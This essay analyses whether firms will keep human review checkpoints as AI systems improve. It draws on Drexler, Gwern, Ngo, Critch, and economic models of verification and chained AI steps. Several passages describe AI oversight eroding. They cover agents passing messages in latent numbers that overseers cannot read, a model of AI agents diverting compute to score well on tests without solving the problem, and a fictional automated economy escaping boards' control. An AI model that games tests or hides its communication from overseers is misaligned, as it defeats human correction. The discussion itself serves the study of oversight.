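Drexler's best example is Biomni, a biomedical system from a group at Stanford, in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is good evidence that a general model can do more with specialised tools, much as a scientist can. It is weaker evidence that many small models will replace a large one, since most of what the model directs is ordinary software and data. Drexler's evidence that such systems are spreading through industry is an AI-written summary that he tells readers not to cite as fact.

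His answer also makes large general models the coordinators, treating generality as one speciality among others. This is a plausible response to economies of scope, but it puts an AI system in the analyst's former role.

### Modular work doesn't need people to connect it

The services view can seem to support both the claim that AI work will be modular, with separate components doing bounded tasks, and the claim that people will connect those components by deciding what each should do and checking its output before passing it on. Most of the arguments from specialisation, reuse, testing and competition support only the first claim. A system can work with or without a person in the middle whether or not it is modular, as the cancellation report illustrates.

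| | A person connects the steps | AI or other software connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Several specialised systems | The analyst checks the table from one system and gives it to another | A coordinating system runs the specialists, and the analyst reads the report |
| One general system | The analyst assigns and checks each step | The system does all the steps, and the analyst reads the report |

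*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that any general capability is in principle a combination of many specialised operations, down to the circuits in a processor. Users don't see these operations or combine them by hand.

Drexler's 2019 report treats coordination as one more AI service, which would give users a seamless way to reach all the others, so it doesn't depend on people to assemble the work of AI services. *Orchestrating Intelligence* goes further and predicts that the cost of coordination will fall as AI systems learn to direct each other. If it does, the AI work can become more modular while an analyst who connects the pieces becomes more expensive by comparison. How well AI coordinators perform has to be measured separately.

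A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* proposes dividing the work even more finely. Each AI system would do the smallest possible piece and then lose its record of that piece, and a model from a different developer would check the result. Ordinary software that people had written and validated beforehand would control the process. This design would involve far more checks than the analyst could carry out, but people would not review the work between pieces.

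People still have a role in Drexler's arrangement, but mostly at a higher level. His 2019 report distinguishes *participation*, where people act inside a process and may delay it, from *guidance*, where they set its aims and assess its results, and *monitoring*, where they watch for trouble. People can guide and monitor from outside the process, so the work doesn't have to wait for them. He made this argument about basic AI research, but expected many applications to need much more human involvement.

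*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), another of Drexler's essays, applies a similar division to large projects in general. Competing AI systems propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised AI agents then carry out the chosen plan, divided into small tasks, while monitoring systems report to people. Drexler adds in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that it is more important that people can understand the proposals than the processes that produced them.

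At the subscription company, the head of sales might choose among three plans for keeping customers, each with a budget and an end date. The analyst would no longer split the work, check the data table or put the pieces together. Drexler's arrangement is cheap partly because it removes most of the integration cost, so its low price is not evidence that firms will keep paying for piece-by-piece review.

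His report gives one good reason to keep a person in the middle of some jobs. He argues that human oversight adds value in engineering design because finding out what people want is part of the work. The same is true when nobody at the subscription company has decided whether customers who switched plans count as lost. This justifies stopping when a person needs to make a decision, but not after every step.

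Choosing plans also differs from setting a standing goal, though an AI system acts in the world in both cases. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later summary of his views, argues that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended aim. When a month-long plan ends, the discounts stop unless the head of sales approves another, whereas a system with a standing goal continues until someone intervenes. If the head of sales approves each new plan without reading it, the two arrangements differ in practice only by a monthly signature.

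## The case that human checkpoints will become too expensive

Under Drexler's arrangement, the head of sales at the subscription company still chooses a plan before anything happens. Several writers on AI doubt that companies will keep paying even for that. They accept that human judgement has some value but argue that each improvement in AI makes it more expensive relative to the rest of the work, so companies that do without it will outcompete those that keep it.

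### The slowest step

The best-known version of the argument comes from Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which displays the best route but lets the driver ignore it. An agent would also drive. Karnofsky thought developers could nearly always separate choosing an action from carrying it out, and have the AI do only the first. AI would then produce only deliverables for a person to judge, because a person would approve and carry out every action.

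Part of Gwern's reply is that agents would be more intelligent than tools. The economic part doesn't depend on this. It starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process can speed up when only some of its steps do. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, and the AI system does the rest *s* times as fast as before, the whole job runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

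times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI system can't push this above 1/*h*. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast.

When the analyst reviews every piece of the cancellation report, the limit is much tighter. The job takes nine and a half hours, including 30 minutes of work by the AI system. An AI system that finished instantly would save only those 30 minutes, and any further saving would require people to spend less time on the job.

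The gain from removing the person also grows as the AI system improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, half of it human time.

| Speed of the AI system | With the person | Without the person | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 h | 5 h | 2× |
| 10 times faster | 5 h 30 min | 30 min | 11× |
| 100 times faster | 5 h 3 min | 3 min | 101× |

The person in the bottom row works as well as the one in the top row. But the gain in speed has become so large that a company might still accept a replacement that is worse in many respects.

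The table shows how long one job takes, which matters a great deal in high-frequency trading but much less for an annual report. A company that isn't in a hurry can run many jobs side by side while each waits for its reviewer, but it then needs more reviewers, who can be hard to find. Gwern cites the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its growing fleet of drones. He also sees signs that the workload was leading overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

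Gwern also thinks people mostly want results and accept advice as a substitute. A driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions to it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly says that AI companies are building agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. This is convincing when people already know what result they want, but less so when finding that out is part of the work, as Drexler argued.

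Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters, and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". That seems right, but permanent pressure can still be weaker than the reasons for resisting it, so its strength has to be measured for each job.

### When the reviewer makes the result worse

People can make results worse as well as slower, as eventually happened in chess. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program during the game. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to the program but still winning games by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the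 wrong square.

A reviewer whose accuracy stays the same can begin to do more harm than good as an AI system's outputs improve. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80 per cent of bad outputs and spoils one per cent of good ones. If 100 outputs in every 1,000 are bad, the reviewer corrects 80 and spoils nine. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer corrects fewer than one on average and spoils about ten. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the reviewer does net harm once fewer than about 12 outputs in 1,000 are bad, without counting the reviewer's salary.

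Reviewers may also get worse at reviewing, because people who rarely have to intervene lose the skill. Gwern suggests this happens to drivers who follow satellite navigation.

But chess is an unusually bad case for the reviewer, because a mistake can lose no more than one game. If letting a bad output through is a hundred times as bad as spoiling a good one, the reviewer in the example remains useful until bad outputs fall to about one in 8,000. Gwern's other example, aviation, is also weaker than it looks. Human error now causes most airline accidents, but accident counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevent.

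In advanced chess, people still prepare the program's openings before the game and look for new ones. This resembles what Drexler calls guidance, where people direct a process from outside. The history of chess is therefore good evidence against a human checkpoint at every move, but much weaker evidence against people choosing the strategy.

### Connections that people can understand

A company could try to keep people in charge by making sure they understand each AI component and what passes between components. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's 2019 report, argues that this is too expensive.

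Many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. Ngo's example is writing his response to Drexler, which drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression and pass it to another that did the writing.

Ngo accepts that advanced AI may be modular, but he objects to requiring that people specify the modules and their connections, or even understand them. He expects systems built under that requirement to be "very uncompetitive" with ones that learn their own internal arrangement, because people aren't clever enough to understand the best arrangements. In machine learning, systems trained as a whole were already beating systems that people had assembled from parts.

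More recent experiments partly support his argument. AI agents usually communicate in text, which forces a language model to reduce a large set of internal numbers to one word at a time. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents pass on the internal numbers instead. This worked better than a single agent and better than a system fine-tuned to reason in written steps, though they present the work as a feasibility study. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, estimates that these messages carry a thousand to ten thousand times as much information as text. That estimate doesn't show how much of the extra information improves the work.

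The same survey reports that researchers have mostly settled on text for final answers and anything else people must oversee, and internal numbers for messages between agents. The subscription company would then get a readable report at the end but nothing readable between the steps. The analyst could still judge the whole report, but couldn't go back to reviewing the pieces without changing the system.

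Readable connections also save money, because they make faults easier to find and let other people build on the work. Suppose readable messages add $2 to the cost of each report, and the company produces 1,000 reports a month. One fault occurs each month, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs five hours to trace it with readable messages, or 40 hours without them. The messages cost $2,000 a month and save $3,500. If faults were a third as frequent, the messages would save less than $1,200 a month, and the company would do better to drop them. Ngo's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it holds in more cases as systems become more reliable.

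Even where readable messages save the company more than they cost, it can store them, let the work continue, and read them only after a failure. Debugging is therefore a poor reason to keep checkpoints, though it is a good reason to keep records.

Ngo expects companies to remove people at the top too, for the sake of efficiency. He argues that a company has no reason to keep a CEO who can't improve on either an AI system's strategic advice or the way another system carries it out. He then expects the separate systems to merge into one that makes and carries out decisions, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. That would be a very broad standing goal, and according to Ngo, Drexler agrees that it would be dangerous. But the CEO's failure to improve the advice doesn't by itself justify merging the systems. Shareholders might keep a CEO to set limits on what the company does,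 or so that someone is accountable for it.

### An owner with too little attention

People also delegate when nobody is in a hurry, because they have too much to decide. One blogger who finds much of Drexler's account persuasive illustrates this with an imaginary pizza company. The owner starts alone and makes every decision, then hires cooks and tells them to follow the recipe exactly. With a few hundred staff, the owner can still control every policy, but doing so takes most of the owner's attention.

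With thousands of staff, detailed instructions no longer work. The owner wants employees to judge for themselves how to balance taste against health, and lets them handle hiring and training. The owner still sets some firm limits, such as a cap of a few per cent on spending for long-term development. To expand further, the owner stops managing and invests in many companies, mostly rewarding those that promise the highest future profits. The owner no longer closely checks how much these companies spend on development.

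The cooks' work is like a series of deliverables, each of which is judged, while the investor's companies have something close to standing goals. Employees in between have wide discretion within limits the owner still sets. The owner gives up control to grow, not because anyone needs a pizza faster.

The example shows that one owner runs out of attention, not that an organisation does. When the pizza company delegates, other people make the decisions. A company with AI systems could likewise hire more managers to review the systems' work, but it will delegate to AI instead if those managers cost more than their decisions are worth.

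The blogger uses the pizza company and the history of chess, where people and programs worked well together for about a decade, to argue that services will come before broader agents. If developers are fairly responsible, the blogger expects AI services to reach human level between a few months and a decade before AI systems of that ability commonly have broad goals. This estimate is an intuition with a wide range, but it suggests that Drexler and his critics could both be right about different periods. Ngo similarly thinks services may well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly all of them. He regards Drexler's account as a better model of the early steps than of the period that worries him most.

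### Partners and rivals

A company's decision also depends on what other companies do. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a fictional "production web". Software companies sell a management assistant that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers, and their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy.

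Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version, engineering jobs disappear before management jobs. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the business, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. The result is the same each time, because competition replaces whichever step is slowest, no matter who performs it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins.

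This extends Amdahl's law from a single job to a whole supply chain. Suppose an order passes through five companies, and a person at each takes a day to approve it, so each company causes a fifth of the delay. If four of them automate their approvals and now take an hour each, the order takes 28 hours, and the last company causes 24 of them. Its reviewer is no slower than before, but customers now have an obvious reason to replace that company. A firm that values its checkpoints might therefore drop them because other firms automated theirs.

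The story ends with human extinction, as the companies use up resources that people need to live. Critics have asked why companies would do this if their AI systems served their owners, since a fully automated company could still give its profits to its shareholders. One answer is that boards would at first meet regularly to correct the automated CEO, but would hold fewer meetings after finding that they slowed the company down. Each board might wish that all the others would slow down too. The critics are right that automation doesn't have to lead to disaster, but companies could still drop checkpoints for the reasons the story gives, even if no disaster followed.

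It is still a story, and its central assumption is that slower companies lose business. Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects probably differ between industries. Customers may prefer a bank or hospital where people check the AI's work. Companies can also agree to slow down together, or governments can make them. Critch's proposals include reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

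### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) turn the argument into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) They argue that chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because a user can judge the output in seconds. Longer and riskier work takes more human time to verify, while the cost of producing it keeps falling.

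In the core of the model, tasks run from easy to hard to automate. The cost of automating task *i* is *i*/*K*, where *K* is the scale of computing power and reusable knowledge. Doubling *K* halves the cost of every task. The cost of verifying a task is

*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is the time until the truth about the output comes out, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. For a program that won't compile, *t* is milliseconds, while for an investment in a start-up it is years. An experienced reviewer can often judge an output before the results are in, so *S* reduces the cost. But *K* doesn't appear in the formula, so more computing power does nothing to make verification cheaper.

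A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person, and can verify the work when verification fits its budget. These two conditions give four zones, shown here with examples from the subscription company.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Sorting billing emails |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing personal offers that affect loyalty years later |
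| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a broken office door |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Deciding which new business to enter |

Suppose AI can cheaply do 40 per cent of tasks and people can afford to verify 30 per cent, and that whether a task falls in one group is independent of whether it falls in the other. Then 12 per cent of all tasks are in the safe zone and 28 per cent are in the runaway risk zone. If *K* doubles, AI can cheaply do 80 per cent of tasks, so the safe zone grows to 24 per cent and the runaway risk zone to 56 per cent.

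Verification may even become more expensive. People learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine tasks beginners learn from. In Catalini and colleagues' model, if people do half as much of this work and don't practise in some other way, their experience eventually halves, which doubles the cost of verifying every task at the same wage. The remaining reviewers also speed up automation, because AI developers can use their corrections as training data. Catalini and colleagues point to falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, which fits their prediction but doesn't measure whether anyone has become worse at reviewing.

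### Why a firm might skip a review that is worth doing

In the model, a firm that can't afford to verify a task may still use AI for it instead of leaving it to people, because the firm keeps all the savings and pays for only part of the damage.

Suppose the subscription company wants an AI system to run a discount campaign. A proper review would cost $4,000 and prevent an expected $10,000 of harm, mostly to customers. If the company would have to pay for only 20 per cent of the harm, skipping the review costs it $2,000 and saves it $4,000. Skipping the review is rational for the company but leaves everyone, taken together, $6,000 worse off. The company would choose the review if it had to pay for more than 40 per cent of the harm.

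Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, a cost that falls on others and is hidden inside work that looks finished. In their model, the damage equals (1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*, where *L* is the amount of AI work in use, *s* is the share that people can reliably verify, and τ is how closely the AI systems follow human intentions. With 1,000 units of AI work, 60 per cent of it verifiable and τ at 0.9, the damage is 40 units. If AI work grows tenfold and reviewers can check no more than before, only six per cent is verifiable and the damage rises to 940 units. Firms also have too little reason to develop better ways of verifying, since other firms share the benefit.

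The model still predicts a role for people, in an arrangement that Catalini and colleagues call a "sandwich". People set the aim, AI systems do the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. Reviewers would check samples, and firms would hire the best reviewers where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare and finance. For work that ends in an output, the sandwich is the whole-deliverable arrangement. The model therefore gives a stronger reason to expect fewer intermediate reviews than to expect standing goals without any human judgement.

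### Does verification have to stay human and slow?

MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time people need to check AI's work as "fixed by biology". The model itself is less absolute, allowing for better monitoring tools, which shorten the wait for evidence, and simulated practice, which builds experience. Catalini and colleagues also recognise that some complex work is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof that people can check without knowing how the AI system found it.

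But part of Catalini and colleagues' conclusion comes from how they define verification. When a check becomes measurable, as with an automated code test, they reclassify it as execution. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour checking each code change, and automated tests now do 50 minutes of that work. The firm has cut the human time per change by five-sixths, but in the model only the remaining ten minutes count as verification, and that work still needs a person and goes no faster than before. The definition helps identify what people still have to do, but it can't show that the total cost of making sure work is right will stay high. Catalini and colleagues also assume a large penalty for shared errors when AI systems check each other, without estimating it.

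Another problem is that the formula counts all the time until the outcome is known as a cost of verification, even if the reviewer works for only an hour, because someone remains responsible throughout. But the company would wait just as long to learn whether a human marketing manager's offers had damaged customer loyalty, and companies routinely let managers make such offers. A long wait is a reason to treat AI differently only if AI makes more frequent or more damaging mistakes than a person, or if nobody can be held responsible for them.

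The claim that firms will verify too little also depends on the economic model used. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to other aims, such as scoring well on a test without solving the problem. When agents divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less, since in this model they care partly about profit. Market prices therefore limit diversion somewhat even where nobody reviews the work, but they limit it less if diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm.

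In Pinter's model, extra spending on verification doesn't always make people better off. When every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly cancels the benefit. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can help, but only if firms do it together. These results depend on the assumption that AI agents value their owner's profit. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion, but such estimates are a weak basis for a forecast. In both models, though, a firm deciding alone ignores the risk it creates for others, so it can save more by removing a checkpoint than the economy as a whole gains.

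## How many human reviews a piece of AI work needs

A firm that drops a checkpoint saves the reviewer's time, but a mistake at that point can then spoil everything the AI system builds on it. Whether dropping it is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the system makes mistakes and how long a review takes. Demirer and colleagues describe this tradeoff with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Their model strongly supports fewer reviews, though the support weakens if longer work takes longer to check or if reviewers miss mistakes.

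### Counting the reviewer's time

In the model, a job is a fixed sequence of steps, all of which must succeed. The firm can pay a person to do a step by hand or give it to an AI system. Each time the system attempts a step, a person spends time *t* writing the request and checking the result. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the *step reliability*. If it fails, the person repeats the request until an attempt succeeds.

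The person always reviews the first attempt and reviews a second with probability 1 − *q*, a third with probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/*q*, the average number of attempts reviewed, so a reviewed step takes *t*/*q* of human time on average.

The firm can also let the system do several consecutive steps and review only the last output, an arrangement called a *chain*. A chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' reliabilities, assuming that failures are independent. If it fails, the system starts again from the first step. The human time for a chain of *n* steps is

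*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*),

where *t* is the time it takes to review the last step. Adding a step to a chain therefore adds no reviewing of its own, but makes it more likely that the whole chain has to run again.

Suppose a job has ten equally reliable steps and a review takes six minutes. The paper doesn't include this example, but its formulas give the following minutes of human time.

| Step reliability | Ten reviews | Two reviews | One review |
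|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 63 | 16 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 37 | 56 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 71 | 212 |

If each step has a 0.95 chance of success, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and the reviewer looks at fewer than two attempts on average before one passes. At 0.8 per step, the chain succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. The reviewer then rejects about eight attempts for each one that passes, and does better to check once in the middle and once at the end.

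One review takes less time than ten when *t*/*q*¹⁰ is smaller than 10*t*/*q*. Rearranging gives *q*⁹ > 1/10, so *q* must be above 10^(−1/9), or about 0.77. That threshold is too low for a firm that can choose any number of reviews, because two reviews take less time than one until *q* reaches about 0.87.

For a long job with equally reliable steps, a firm that cared only about reviewers' time would set the chain length at 1/ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the chance that a step succeeds. This is close to one divided by the failure rate, so a system that fails one step in 20 would do about 20 steps between reviews, and one that fails one step in 100 would do about 100. Only 37 per cent of chains of that length succeed, so reviewers would reject nearly two in three.

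Few managers would be happy with that, and it looks better than it is because the model treats each attempt as free. Demirer and colleagues justify this by noting that firms often pay for AI by subscription, and they argue that a charge for each attempt wouldn't change the forces in the model. But it would change how many steps a firm should chain before a review. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the system runs about 17 steps on average with a chain of ten, counting repeats, and between ten and eleven with separate reviews. If the reviewer costs $100 an hour, the chain is still cheaper unless a step costs more than about $14 to run.

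The best number of reviews also changes in jumps. With ten steps, it is two while reliability is between about 0.78 and 0.87, and then drops to one. Improving a system from 0.8 to 0.86 therefore doesn't change the number of reviews needed, but a further improvement to 0.88 halves it. The paper finds that, in general, better AI brings smaller and smaller gains until a new arrangement becomes worthwhile, when the gains from further improvement typically jump. A firm that has kept the same checkpoints through several model upgrades could therefore drop many of them at the next upgrade.

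### Why AI may get a step that people do better

If the firm considered each step separately, it would give AI only the steps where *t*/*q* is less than the time a person needs to do the work. But in a chain, the firm never reviews the middle steps, so the time it would take to check them no longer matters.

The paper illustrates this with three steps. At the subscription company, these might be assembling the customer records, deciding which plan changes count as cancellations, and drawing a chart. Assembling the records takes 25 minutes by hand and 25 minutes to review, and the AI system gets it right 95 per cent of the time. Deciding which changes count takes six minutes by hand and three and a half to review, but the system gets it right only 30 per cent of the time. Drawing the chart takes eight minutes by hand and four to review, and the system gets it right 90 per cent of the time.

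If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two and AI should do only the chart. The paper compares that arrangement with a chain of all three steps, and the same formula gives the times for the two arrangements in between.

| Records | What counts as a cancellation | Chart | Human minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | AI, reviewed | 35.4 |
| Person | AI | AI, reviewed | 39.8 |
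| AI | AI, reviewed | AI, reviewed | 16.7 |
| AI | AI | AI, reviewed | 15.6 |

The chain of three takes less than half as long as the first arrangement, even though the system is bad at the middle step. If a person did that step, the chain would break there, and someone would have to spend 25 minutes on the records. When the system does it, a four-minute look at the chart replaces that work. The middle step goes to AI only because it lies between two steps that AI does well; the second row shows that it isn't worth handing over on its own.

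The paper proves more generally that, however large a person's advantage at a step, it would be cheapest to give that step to AI with certain neighbouring steps. The proof holds the rest of the job fixed, so it doesn't show the best way to arrange a whole job.

The paper gives too little attention to the third row. Reviewing what counts as a cancellation, as well as the chart, adds only about a minute, and most firms would surely pay for that minute when the system gets this step wrong 70 per cent of the time. The example is good evidence that firms will hand over steps that AI does badly, but not that they will stop checking them.

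*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a related result by starting with the worker's time rather than the number of reviews. In its model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad task lowers the quality of the whole product, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

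A firm can gain by giving a machine a task that the machine does worse than a worker would. Suppose a worker has four hours for two tasks, each hour raises a task's quality by 0.25, and the quality of the finished product is the two tasks' qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends two hours on each task, both reach 0.5 and the product's quality is 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend all four hours on the other and do it perfectly, which raises the product's quality to 0.4.

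Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when machines improve smoothly, and that workers' income can rise while machines take over only some tasks, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. For reviewing, this implies that people can use the time they save on other parts of the job. A firm that drops eight routine reviews could spend part of that time on the one or two steps where a mistake would do the most damage.

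The worker may also have learned something useful from the routine steps. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) starts from the observation that doing one task often makes a person better at related tasks. An analyst who has spent years fetching billing records knows what they look like when something is wrong. Workers may keep doing some tasks that machines could do because the practice helps them with tasks that machines can't. Automating the first few of these related tasks adds little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more. This gives firms another reason to hand over work in blocks. Learning across tasks also supports Catalini and colleagues' point that automation can erode reviewers' experience, which the chain model treats as fixed.

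### When longer work takes longer to review

The chain model depends most on the assumption that a final review takes the same time however many steps came before it. Demirer and colleagues argue that checking a report takes the same effort whether the AI system only drafted it or also did the analysis. That is true if the reviewer reads only the report, but an analyst who wants to know whether the data included people who merely switched plans has to open the data as well.

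If review time grows with the square root of the number of steps, a review of ten steps takes about 19 minutes. One review then takes less time on average than ten when *q*⁹ is greater than √10/10, or when *q* is above 10^(−1/18), about 0.88. If review time grows in proportion to the number of steps, a single review takes 60 minutes, the same as ten short ones. The person must then repeat all 60 minutes after any failure, so a single review can never take less time on average than ten.

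| Growth of review time | One review of ten steps | Total human time at *q* = 0.95 | One review beats ten above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 min | 10 min | 0.77 |
| Square root | 19 min | 32 min | 0.88 |
| Proportional | 60 min | 100 min | never |

Ten separate reviews take 63 minutes at that reliability, so one review still halves the time in the second row but adds 37 minutes in the third.

The paper notes in a footnote that even if each step added some reviewing time, chaining would still save time as long as the addition was smaller than the time needed to do the step separately. This condition is slightly too loose, because the person repeats the added reviewing whenever the chain fails. In the ten-step example with a reliability of 0.95, a separately reviewed step takes the person 6.3 minutes. If every step after the first added four minutes to the final review, a chain of ten would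 take 70 minutes, compared with 63 for separate reviews. Chaining saves time in this example only if the addition stays below about three and a half minutes per step.

So the argument for fewer reviews depends on both reliable AI and outputs that people can judge without retracing how the system made them. A program with good tests may be close to the first row of the table, and a legal argument in which any citation might be invented is probably closer to the last, but only measured review times can show where real work falls.

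### When the reviewer misses mistakes

The model also assumes that reviewers catch everything. If they don't, fewer reviews save time but let more faulty work through, and the firm has to estimate what the faults cost.

Suppose again that each of the ten steps has a reliability of 0.95, and that a reviewer now checks each step and catches 80 per cent of mistakes. In 100 attempts at a step, the system gets 95 right and five wrong. The reviewer catches four of the five and accepts the other, so one in every 96 accepted outputs is faulty. Over ten steps, the chance that at least one faulty output gets through is 1 − (95/96)¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

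In 100 attempts at the whole chain, about 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If a person who sees only the finished product catches half of the faulty ones, they accept 20 wrong results along with the 60 right ones, so a quarter of the accepted work is faulty. The table adds a middle case with two reviews that each catch 65 per cent. All three catch rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Reviews | Share of faulty outputs each review catches | Human time | Finished jobs with a fault |
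|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 80% | 62.5 min | 9.9% |
| Two | 65% | 14.1 min | 17.7% |
| One | 50% | 7.5 min | 25.1% |

Going from one review to ten adds 55 minutes per job, or about $92 at $100 an hour, and prevents about 15 faults in every 100 jobs. The extra reviews pay for themselves once a fault costs about $600. That is a small loss for a fault in a report that decides a year's marketing budget, but a large one for a fault in an internal summary that two people will read.

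However, a firm with these numbers would rarely choose between one review and ten. Adding a review in the middle is worthwhile once a fault costs about $150, but going from two reviews to ten is worthwhile only if a fault costs more than $1,000. Between those two costs, two reviews are best.

The result depends more on whether early mistakes are still visible at the end than on the number of reviews. If the final reviewer also caught 80 per cent of faulty jobs, the single review would leave 12 per cent of finished work faulty, only two points more than the ten reviews. The ten reviews would then be worth paying for only if a fault cost at least about $4,800. So a firm that wants fewer reviews could benefit from spending money to make mistakes easier to see, for example by having the AI system list on the first page of the report every definition it used.

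Missed mistakes also undermine the paper's most striking example. If a reviewer of the chart catches only half of the faulty attempts, about 59 per cent of the charts that pass will be wrong, because the system so often gets the definition of a cancellation wrong. The human time drops to a little over six minutes because the reviewer rejects fewer attempts, so a firm that tracked only hours would see an improvement.

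In the longer-run version of the model, firms can also redesign jobs and pay people according to the skills a job requires. A worker overseeing a chain then needs only the skill to review its last output, not to do the earlier steps, and the lower wage bill is one way chains save money. But a person who has never built a customer data table is less likely to suspect that a percentage comes from a bad one. The model includes the saving in wages but not the greater risk of missed errors, because its reviewers catch every error.

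### Pricing a week of work

A calculation published in February 2026 gives a much more pessimistic estimate for long unreviewed work. It starts from time horizons instead of step reliabilities, and assumes that reviewing each attempt takes 20 per cent of the task's length. Each AI attempt at a one-week task (40 hours of skilled human work) would then take eight hours to review.

The calculation gives the chance of success on a task of length *L*, for a system with a time horizon of *T*, as

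0.5^((*L*/*T*)^κ).

If κ is 1, the risk of failure in each hour stays the same however long the system has been working. A value below 1 means the risk falls the longer the system works without failing. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a constant risk after looking at METR's data. In a reanalysis, Gus Hamilton found that values of κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 might fit leading models equally well. The calculation uses 0.7.

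With a horizon of five hours, a system succeeds at a one-week task about 5 per cent of the time, so it needs 19.5 attempts on average. Each attempt costs $704 to run and $1,200 to review, at $150 an hour. The total is $37,172, compared with $6,000 for a person to do the work. Reviewing accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total, so using AI for the task would cost more than using a person even if computing were free.

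Horizons have grown a good deal since then. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In the same formula, a 27-hour horizon raises the chance of success to 40 per cent and cuts the number of attempts to two and a half. Each attempt still costs $1,904, so the total falls to about $4,700, which makes AI cheaper than the person. The total drops below $6,000 once the horizon passes about 19 and a half hours.

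The original calculation assumed that horizons would double every seven months, which would have brought them to 27 hours in mid-2027. Progress has been faster, although METR's new tasks differ from its old ones, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The saving disappears if the system costs much more to run or the task is twice as long. The $4,700 figure assumes the original price of 22 cents for each action the system takes, and more capable models may cost more. At 30 cents the week's work costs about $5,400, and above roughly 38 cents the person is cheaper again. A two-week task at the same horizon costs about $16,800 at the original price, compared with $12,000 for a person.

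The calculation is a better argument for dividing work than for leaving it to people. If the company splits the week into five one-day tasks and reviews each, the whole week costs about $2,560 by the same formula with a 27-hour horizon. Even with a five-hour horizon it costs about $4,990, which is less than the person's $6,000. Dividing the work helps because a failure wastes only one day, even though the system is less likely to get through five separate days without a failure than through one continuous week (23 per cent against 40). Under this formula, each fresh start brings back the higher risk of the early hours.

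The chain model led to the opposite recommendation at high reliabilities because it assumed a fixed review time. Here review time is proportional to task length, so longer chains are never better. The figures for one-day tasks leave out the time a person spends dividing the week's work into five parts and reassembling them, so they don't show that dividing the work saves time overall. They do show that the number of checkpoints needed depends on how review time grows with task length as well as on reliability.

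The formula leaves out several other things, which pull in different directions:

- It throws away all of a failed attempt. In practice a person can often keep most of a week's work and repair the rest, which would make AI cheaper than the formula suggests.
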